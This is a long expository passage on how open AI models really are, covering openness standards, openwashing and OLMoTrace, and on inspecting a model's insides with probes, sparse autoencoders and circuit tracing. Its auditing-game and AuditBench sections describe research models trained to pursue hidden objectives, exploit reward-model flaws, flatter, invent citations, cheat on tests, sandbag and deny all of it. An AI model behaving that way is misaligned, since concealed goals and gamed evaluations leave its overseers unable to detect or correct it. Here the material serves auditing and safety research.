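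The company can also change the model between tests, and once it withdraws a version, nobody can repeat a finding about that version. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a team that tested ChatGPT's mathematics through its web page. The team could not find out which version it was testing or how much randomness the company had set.

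The next level is access to output probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, but a chat service normally shows only the chosen word. With the probabilities, the group can see whether "refuse" had a 51% or a 99% chance of being chosen. It can also measure how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the three words of an insult have probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.05, the model will open its answer with that insult about once in 20,000 times. The probabilities don't show what inside the model produces them.

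With the weights, the group can run its own copy of the model, which nobody else can change or withdraw. It can record the network's internal activity, disable parts of the network, and fine-tune it. For example, it could look for activity that represents a career break and check whether suppressing that activity changes the recommendation. The group must still trust that the lender runs the published model and not a fine-tuned version. It also can't tell from the weights why training produced them.

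Training code shows what the developers set out to do, including their rules for filtering data. The group might find that a filter against adult content also removes pages that mention childbirth, but the code would not show how many. Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, show when a behaviour appeared. The group can run its pairs of letters on each copy and may find that the gap opened halfway through. The group would need the training data to learn what text the model was being trained on at that point.

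| Released | A question an outsider can answer | A question that stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only access | Does mentioning a career break raise the refusal rate? | How close were the individual decisions? |
| Output probabilities | How close were they, and how likely is a rare bad answer? | Which part of the network produces the difference? |
| Weights | Does disabling that part remove the difference? | What did the developers filter, and what did they train the model to do? |
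| Training code | Which filters and training goals did they use? | When during training did the difference appear? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Between which two saved copies did it appear? | What text did the model see in between? |
| Training data | What does that text contain about career breaks? | Which passages caused the difference? |

Even at the highest level of openness, an outsider can't be sure which training passages caused a model's behavior, because every passage adjusts the same weights. The surest way to find out is to retrain the model without the suspect passages, which few outsiders can afford.

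### Two standards for "open source"

"Open" can refer to several of these levels, and two organisations have tried to define it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, so the developer has to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model, including the code that processed the data.

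The rule on the data themselves is looser. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that a developer need not release them, but must supply enough information for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the public data and where to find them, and any data available from third parties, including for a fee. The final text requires a "complete" description, where a draft by the Open Source Initiative had required a "detailed" one.

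Critics of this rule want the data released because they see training data as the equivalent of a program's source code. The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison in its FAQ. It argues that source code is the form in which a programmer would prefer to change a program, whereas people who change a model do not necessarily start from its training data, since they can fine-tune the weights. According to an article on All Things Open, a duty to publish the data could also force developers to break copyright law, and would rule out any open-source model built on private data such as medical records.

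The second argument is hard to answer, but the first concerns only modification. The Initiative itself says that training data are important for studying a model, which is one of the four freedoms. Even a complete description of the data would not let a consumer group search the data for a particular sentence. The first argument is open to doubt even for modification. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a developer who thinks a model would be safer if it had never been trained on Reddit. She cannot test the idea by fine-tuning, because the model has already been trained on Reddit.

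Some independent researchers were satisfied with the compromise. Biderman, speaking for EleutherAI in Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, called the definition a necessary step that supports researchers like them. The article predicted more trouble from companies such as Meta, which released weights but did not disclose their training data.

The other standard, the Linux Foundation's *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), separates two meanings of "open". It uses "completeness" for how many parts of a model the developer releases, and "openness" for whether the licences let people use those parts freely. A model can qualify for one of three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below it.

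| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper |

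The Initiative's definition falls between Class II and Class I. It requires the data-preparation code and a much fuller description of the data than Class II does, but not the data or the checkpoints. Class I requires the data, but accepts them under any licence or none because most training text is copyrighted. A Class III model may be impossible to trace back to its sources, and White and colleagues acknowledge that this class doesn't provide enough for people to confirm all of the developer's claims.

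Licences matter a lot in both standards but less for inspection. White and colleagues do not count BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, as open, because its licence restricts its use. But BLOOM came with documented training data, so an outsider can check more about it than about a Class III model with a fully open licence.

### Openwashing

Openwashing is the practice of calling a model open source when its licence restricts its use or its developer has withheld the parts needed to study it. White and colleagues attribute part of it to confusion, since developers often apply software licences to weights, which are data. About 65% of the models and 72% of the data sets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence at all.

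Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The finding is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the open models Mozilla supports. But the ten criteria that Mozilla prints as "the OSI definition" come from the OSI's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data, so the basis for the comparison is a little muddled.

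A licence can fall short too. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) cites Mistral Medium 3.5, a French model whose weights anyone can download. The company modified its standard open-source licence with an exception based on revenue. Under White and colleagues' rules, a modified licence with restrictions keeps a model out of even the lowest class. This may not matter to a researcher who wants to examine the network. Openwashing harms inspection when the label leads people to assume that an outsider could have checked the data.

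### Fully open models and OLMoTrace

A few developers do release everything. EleutherAI's Pythia, from 2023, was an early family of language models made for this kind of study. EleutherAI trained models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, and published the data, the code and many checkpoints for each. A researcher can find the text used to train a model between two checkpoints, change something in it, and resume training from the earlier checkpoint. For the lender's model, that would mean removing advice columns about career breaks and seeing whether the gap in refusals still appeared. This tests whether the columns caused the gap, and takes much less computation than training a model from the start.

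Pythia's models are small and old. OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, applies the same policy to a more modern model and extends it to the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Mozilla credits a Swiss public consortium with releasing the weights, data and training code for Apertus, also from 2025. Models in wide use rarely come with their data, although Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests, had downloadable weights. Findings from OLMo about how training text influences a model may or may not hold for the models that most people use.

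The Allen Institute also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with the model's training text.

1. Starting from each word of the answer, find the longest run of words that also occurs, exactly, somewhere in the training text.
2. Drop any run that lies inside a longer one, and keep the runs that are long or contain unusual words.
3. Fetch the documents in which those runs occur, and put the ones closest in subject to the question and answer at the top.
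4. Highlight the runs in the answer and show the documents beside it.

The first step is feasible because the institute has indexed the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. A text of a trillion words needs only about 40 halvings.

In another invented example, somebody asks the model about Anna Holt, who runs a bakery. It answers that she "resigned as treasurer of the rowing club after auditors found money missing". OLMoTrace highlights everything after her name and shows an old newspaper report in which those words describe a man called Peter Marsh. Holt then searches the published data for her name and finds two pages, both about bread.

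The match proves that the phrase was in the training text, where it referred to somebody else. She can now show that the only source anybody has found does not support the accusation. The match does not prove that the report caused the answer. The model might have assembled the sentence from many other stories about treasurers and missing money, and would perhaps have produced it without this report. The length of the match also matters, because a run of a dozen unusual words is unlikely to coincide by chance, while "after auditors found" probably occurs in thousands of documents. To establish whether the report caused the answer, somebody would have to remove it and all close copies, train the model again, and repeat the question.

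Finding no match in OLMoTrace is even weaker evidence, because the model may have paraphrased a source and an exact search cannot find paraphrases. A match also does not show that a statement is true, since the training text contains many errors. Marcus thinks the central question in AI is arguably how much models repeat their training data and how much they go beyond it. Exact matching can give a minimum figure for the repetition, but only for models whose training data is public.

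Publishing training data also lets people check it for faults without querying a model trained on it. Researchers found illegal images this way in LAION-5B, a public collection used to train image generators.

### Which research needs the weights

Miller and colleagues tried to measure what access to weights adds. They chose eight families of open-weight models released between 2019 and April 2024, including GPT-2, Mistral and two generations of Llama, and looked up the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract, up to 100 per family. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. They read these papers and recorded what each team had done, supporting every entry with a quotation. They then did the same for about 200 papers on closed models, 137 of which had used such a model.

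| What researchers did with the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it | 67% | In a limited way |
| Examined its weights or internal activity | 27% | In a very limited way |
| Compressed it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% | No |
| Continued its general training on large new data sets | 8% | No |
| Combined it with other models | 8% | No |
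| Tested how it ran on different hardware | 1% | No |

Researchers did almost nothing with closed models except send prompts. None of the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 in the main sample involved fine-tuning a closed model, and Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that did, all through OpenAI's service. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, half the limit from earlier in the project, and offered a handful of settings. Users could see a few measures of training progress but could not inspect the network.

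Prompting still supports a lot of research. Teams have used it to compare the programming ability of 26 models, look for mistakes in how models describe pictures, and show that models express too much confidence in their answers. The confidence study acknowledges that seeing the scores behind the probabilities would have eased some of its difficulties.

Miller and colleagues selected the 258 papers because the work in them required weights, so the percentages do not show how often AI research in general needs weights. The sample also leaves out everything after 2024 and any paper that used a model without naming it up front. Most of the research in the sample was not inspection. Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, typically to make it better at something such as chemistry or Chinese. The 27% that examined a model's insides come closest to the scrutiny that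 supporters of openness have in mind, and some of that research was meant to find ways to attack the model. None of the eight families came with its original training data, so the study shows what people can do with the third rung of the ladder, not the sixth.

### How much companies disclose

A company can also describe its model without releasing any part of it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the makers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses how much computing it used. The third and latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

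The fall from 58 to 41 is partly due to a stricter test. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and raised the standard for several of them, so the two scores do not measure quite the same thing. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. But some of the decline is real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the scores, points out that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and no longer does. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, compared with an average fall of 17.

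The five companies scored on open-weight models averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight closed companies, based on the published averages. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole advantage. They averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the closed group. Publishing weights therefore does not reliably come with an explanation of how they were produced. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. An outsider who has the data can check that overlap directly, but without it cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

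### Whether open weights count as transparency

People who download an open-weight model can't see how its makers built it or what they trained it on. James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), thinks the public argument about these models overlooks this, and he calls what users get only "open distribution". Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that he considers open weights progress and sympathises with an August 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned the American government against restricting them too early. He wants developers to meet the Linux Foundation's Class I, although he would accept a thorough, auditable account in place of the data themselves, which is slightly less than Class I requires.

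Marcus is harsher, comparing an open-weight model to a cake without its recipe. People can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. He says outsiders cannot find out, among other things, how biased the training data is, how much of it is under copyright, or whether it contains instructions relevant to biological weapons or the answers to benchmark tests.

He is right about every item, all of which concern data. The evidence gives less support to his broader claim that open weights offer few of the advantages of open source. Anyone with the weights can study how a network works and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Miller and colleagues found dozens of papers that examined models in ways closed services did not allow. The Open Source Initiative takes the middle position that weights alone may be enough for some low-stakes uses but not for medicine, self-driving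 cars or lending.

The disagreement matters for accountability because weights are evidence about a product, but much of what a forum might want to judge is the conduct of the company that made it. The consumer group can use weights to show that a model penalises career breaks. To show that the developers filtered the data carelessly or took text they had no right to use, it needs the code and the data, or at least an honest description of them.

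Marcus adds that regulators cannot look at the data either, which is true if they rely on what companies publish. But a law could entitle regulators to see the data in private, and a developer could let chosen researchers do the same through structured access, which would avoid the copyright and privacy problems of publishing the data.

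## How researchers study the inside of an open model

Suppose the lender publishes the weights of the model that reads its applicants' letters. The consumer group that suspects the lender of penalising career breaks can download the weights, but the file labels each table of numbers only with its layer and its role in the calculation. To learn how the model processes a letter, the group has to run it on some letters and record the intermediate calculations.

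### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and passes the list through dozens of layers. In each layer, the attention part copies information from one token's list to another's, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each list separately, and both add their results to the list. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the text the model is processing, while its weights stay the same.

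The group is unlikely to find a single unit of the network that responds only to career breaks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that one unit often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across a token's whole list of activations, such as "a lot of the first number, a little of the second, none of the third". The more closely the activations match the pattern, the more strongly the concept is present.

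If the group already knows which concept it wants, it can find the direction with a probe.

1. Collect letters that mention a career break and similar letters that don't.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations x at one layer.
3. Fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the first kind of letter and negative for the second.
4. Check the formula on letters that played no part in the fitting.

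A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about the career break, but the model may not use that information, just as a bank may record an applicant's age without ever consulting it. To test whether the model uses it, the group subtracts the probe's direction from the activations while the model reads a letter, lets the remaining layers run, and counts the refusals again. If the refusal rate for letters with a career break falls from 30% to the 20% that other applicants get, the direction accounts for the extra refusals. The group should also try subtracting a random direction of the same size, because any disturbance might change some answers.

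Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations, which they call steering. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used pairs of honest and dishonest responses to steer a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty. They subtracted the dishonest responses' activations at layer 40 from the honest ones' and added the difference to the activations at every token.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

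A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder was meant to remove this limit. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first without giving it any labels. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it with two formulas. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of amounts f:

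f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those amounts:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, which is one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies every direction by its amount and adds them up. There are many more latents than there are numbers in x, since the model may represent more concepts than it has units. The function σ keeps an amount if it is above a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training adjusts the weights, the constants b and the thresholds to minimise

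L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second adds a penalty of λ for each nonzero latent, much as CORELS penalises each rule in a list. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from many latents that mean nothing in particular. The penalty makes training favour descriptions that use only a few latents, and researchers hope these correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

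In an invented example, a layer has two numbers per token and the autoencoder has three latents. The constants b are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and each threshold is 1.6. One token has activations x = (1.3, 1.5).

| Latent | Direction | Amount before the threshold | Amount after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "career break" | (1, 0) | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2, "illness" | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |
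| 3, "bankruptcy" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98 | 1.98 |

Only the third latent remains. The decoder multiplies its direction by 1.98 and gets x̂ = (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is about 0.02, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. The first two latents could have rebuilt x exactly, but with both active the loss would have been 0.2. If λ were 0.01, the pair would have the lower loss, 0.02 compared with 0.03 for the single latent.

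The penalty λ can therefore decide whether the letter appears to be about a bankruptcy or about a career break and an illness, and nothing in the formula ensures that the description with the lower loss is the true one. McDougall and colleagues list this among the open problems. In small test models, sparse autoencoders have merged independent features into false combinations because that made the description sparser, and researchers don't know how often this happens in real models. The thresholds cause a different error. They help by silencing latents that respond only because their directions overlap with another, but they can also silence a real signal. In the example, a faint mention of a career break, with activations of (1, 0), is below every threshold, so the autoencoder misses it.

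Real autoencoders are much bigger. Those in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and a million latents, and the team aimed for between 10 and 150 of them to be active at once. Their latents also don't come with names like those in the table above. Naming a latent requires reading the passages that activate it and working out what they have in common, and for a million latents, researchers usually have another language model do this. McDougall and colleagues showed a model some passages that activated a latent and some that did not, and asked it for an explanation. They then tested whether a model given only the explanation could pick out the activating passages from a mixed list. Latents that were active on many passages scored slightly worse.

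### Tests of whether the latents are useful

Because nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, it is hard to know whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had released an earlier set of autoencoders, instead tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, even when the user had included a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around a model's safeguards. The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts of other kinds for testing. The test prompts included jailbreaks absent from the training set and innocent requests about nasty text, such as repeating it in capital letters.

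An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one latent failed to fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ also did worse than one on the original activations x, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues do not claim to know why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder worked correctly and the linear probe combined many concepts.

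Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that combinations of probes that included autoencoders did not consistently beat combinations without them. Because there is no true list of a language model's features to check against, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result makes it harder to trust that a latent with a plausible name stands for something the model uses.

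Smith's team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. The team had quickly learned from the latents that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as a closing bracket, which a probe could have learned by mistake. This advantage may be small, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported similar results using simpler methods to find faulty data.

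These results are less discouraging for the consumer group because it suspects a specific fault and can easily write letters with and without career breaks. It can therefore use a probe, which is accurate and takes little compute. The case for sparse autoencoders has always been stronger for finding faults that nobody suspects. A test on harmful prompts does not measure that ability, because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

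### Tracing a circuit

A probe or a latent shows that a concept is present at one point in the network. Circuit tracing is meant to show how one concept leads to another and finally to the output. Ameisen's team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what an MLP does to its input instead of rebuilding the input. In the team's "cross-layer" version, a feature (their word for a latent) reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

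1. Train the transcoder, and put its features in place of the model's MLPs. The result is a replacement model made of parts that people can hope to label.
2. Choose one prompt, and record the attention patterns and the transcoder's errors on it. Hold the patterns fixed and add the errors back, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. With attention fixed, the effect is the feature's activation multiplied by a connection strength, and a feature's total input is the sum of these effects.
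4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. Group similar features, label them, and test the account by changing some of them in the original model.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gives an example of the last step. A model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the traced circuit seems to go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lin suppressed the features for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed those for "Texas", it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a feature for California produced "Sacramento". Lin calls this pretty strong evidence for the circuit, though not proof. These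 tests could have contradicted the proposed circuit, whereas a saliency map can look right whatever the network does.

The replacement model still imitates the original, so Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a black box applies to it. Before the errors were added back, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The team had left out easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident. Adding the errors back makes the outputs agree but explains nothing, and the errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs.

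The method also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each to features for writing that word's first letter, but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers think "National" mainly affects where the model attends. The research group OpenMOSS has since extended the method to attention, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public version for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

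More seriously, a circuit can predict the output correctly and still misrepresent the steps that produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model of logical operations whose workings were known. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. In Lin's example, a graph might show Dallas leading straight to Austin when the network had gone through Texas. The training penalty on active features encourages this, because a shorter path uses fewer of them. The paper also offers preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by changing features in the original model, as Lin did. Ameisen and colleagues found that such changes generally had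 the effects their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

Even a correct graph is hard to read. A short prompt can produce millions of connections before pruning, and often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain afterward. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so the consumer group would learn how the model reached its recommendation on one letter, and would have to trace many more to show that career breaks generally have this effect.

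### The tools and models open to outsiders

Training autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of a model is expensive, so most outsiders rely on sets that companies have published. Google DeepMind released one of the largest in December 2025, and its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents the set as a way to speed up safety research. The set covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of the open-weight model Gemma 3. The interpretability team had lost much of its enthusiasm for the technique before the release, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the technique had become a lower priority.

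In May 2025, Anthropic published code that outsiders can use to trace circuits, share the graphs and test them by changing features (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People can do some of this in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website whose developers worked with Anthropic on the release. Anthropic's code runs on open-weight models, so nobody can use it to look inside Claude. The *circuit-tracer* documentation (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the models for which transcoders exist. According to the documentation, a free online notebook is enough for work on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

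| Open-weight model | Parameters | Published tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, circuit tracing |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Circuit tracing, also in a browser |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Circuit tracing |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Circuit tracing |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Circuit tracing |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Sparse autoencoders from the company Goodfire |

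People can use probes and steering on any open-weight model they have the hardware to run, because these methods need no ready-made parts. For more elaborate methods, their choice depends largely on which models a few companies decided to support. If the lender had fine-tuned Gemma 3, the consumer group could start with Google's autoencoders, although the autoencoders might miss whatever the fine-tuning had added.

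### Auditing games

The natural way to test all these methods is to hide a fault in a model and see whether researchers can use them to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, which they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams that did not know the objective.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that developers use in training to score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Reward models have flaws that a language model can learn to exploit. Marks's team wrote documents describing about 50 invented flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers with unnecessary decimal places, and trained the model on these documents. The team then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws in its answers and to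 deny doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that a determined audit can uncover something a model has been trained to conceal, but four results are too few to establish which methods or what kind of access led to success. A team also cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Some clues were available without reading any activations. In one technique, the auditor gives the model the beginning of a text about an assistant with strange habits, ending in "the root cause of these behaviors is that", and lets it continue. In the original study, 11.4% of the continuations mentioned the reward model's biases. At that rate, the chance of getting at least one such hint in ten attempts is about 70%.

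That result was not reproduced in a public copy of the model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler procedure, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model even exploited the five flaws they had left out of the later stages of training, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never admitted anything, even to an automated questioner with access to the secret, and the unfinished-text technique also failed.

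The researchers then examined the model with Goodfire's published autoencoder. Among the 20 most active latents, they found one that activated whenever the model exploited a flaw, whether by quoting a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. It also activated on the documents that described the flaws. But it activated on chemistry terms too, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They did not run an auditing game with the copy, and they say they are unsure whether an auditing team would have recognized the latent's significance.

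### Internal tools against plain questioning in AuditBench

AuditBench repeats the game on a larger scale, with software in place of the teams. Sheshadri, who also led the replication, and his co-authors gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, among them flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations on AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using chats that demonstrated it for some models and 40,000 documents that described it for others. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them evasive answers or, more effectively, by also penalising confessions. With 14 behaviours and two methods at each stage, this produced 56 models.

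The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. In every run it could chat with the target, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing many openings | 58.0% |
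| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the auditor chooses, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools only sent and read text. Five other tools used the model's activations. These included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and "activation oracles", which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on chats with the same weaker training. When the training against confession was stronger, the agent did three to four points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

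Internal tools worked better than plain questioning on some models, but not as well as better questioning methods. In the easiest setting, the agent found one behaviour, scepticism about regulating AI, in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with the plain-text tool. The autoencoder's latents for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. For a model that gave only favourable feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Letting the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in nearly every run, because it wrote messages from fictional users who said they worked for Anthropic.

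The agent was part of the problem. When a model was trained to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder surfaced latents about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on them. It also ignored some good tools. When it had to write its own openings for plain text, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs. A skilled person or a better agent might get more out of the activations than this fairly simple one did. The 35.5% figure is also generous, because each run allowed ten guesses.

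The faults were also unusual because researchers had implanted them by short, narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations. Faults that arise gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find, so in this respect AuditBench probably overstates how well the internal tools work. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite two studies in which questioning did worse. In one, an auditing game where some models deliberately underperformed, auditors who could not see inside the models failed to identify the underperforming ones. In the other, an agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning far more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. The consumer group could use that comparison if the lender had fine-tuned a public model and the group had both sets of weights.

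Open weights help even an auditor who never looks at an activation. The three best tools in AuditBench do not read activations, but they need control over the raw text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An ordinary chat window hides those markers, so the AuditBench results do not show that query-only access is enough. Someone with the weights can arrange the text in any way and run as many attempts as the hardware allows.

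### Why outsiders need to repeat the laboratories' work

Anthropic has applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model, using a transcoder with up to 30 million features. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the resulting graphs. Much of their content depends on judgement, since researchers choose which prompts to present and how to group and name hundreds of features. A company that sells a model benefits from a reassuring account of how it works, and even researchers with no such motive can settle too soon on a neat explanation. The laboratories have published results that count against their own methods, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders, which is some evidence of good faith. Readers still cannot tell what a company has left out.

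When researchers replicated the auditing game with a public model, the text-continuation technique hardly ever revealed the model's objective, though it had done so fairly often with Anthropic's original model. The two differed in both base model and training procedure, so nobody knows which difference was responsible, but someone who had read only the original study might have recommended the technique too confidently. Because the public model's weights and training data are available, anyone can investigate further.

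Outsiders have started to check circuit tracing. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, so that they could tell whether its results were right. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research had published a joint review, for which four teams built and compared eleven kinds of transcoder. Individuals also do this work. Lin and his co-authors describe how Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field, produced a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, using six open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. He used a program that lets AI coding agents repeat published experiments, so this kind of check now takes little work, although somebody still has to check the replication.

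All these replications use open, mostly small models. If a finding about Claude also appears in six small models, it is probably not a quirk of Claude, but if it doesn't appear, Claude may just be different. Outsiders can't determine from either result whether Anthropic described its own model correctly. To check that, independent researchers would have to run experiments on the closed model's activations, which a company could allow through remote access without releasing the weights.

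## Whether inspection has led to accountability

Finding a fault in a model does not oblige anyone to correct it. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires the responsible organisation to answer to a forum. Outsiders have made organisations do this in some well-documented cases but not in others, and their success did not always depend on how much of the model they could see.

### COMPAS and a wrongly ticked box

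Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, calculated its reoffending scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company told reporters that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret.

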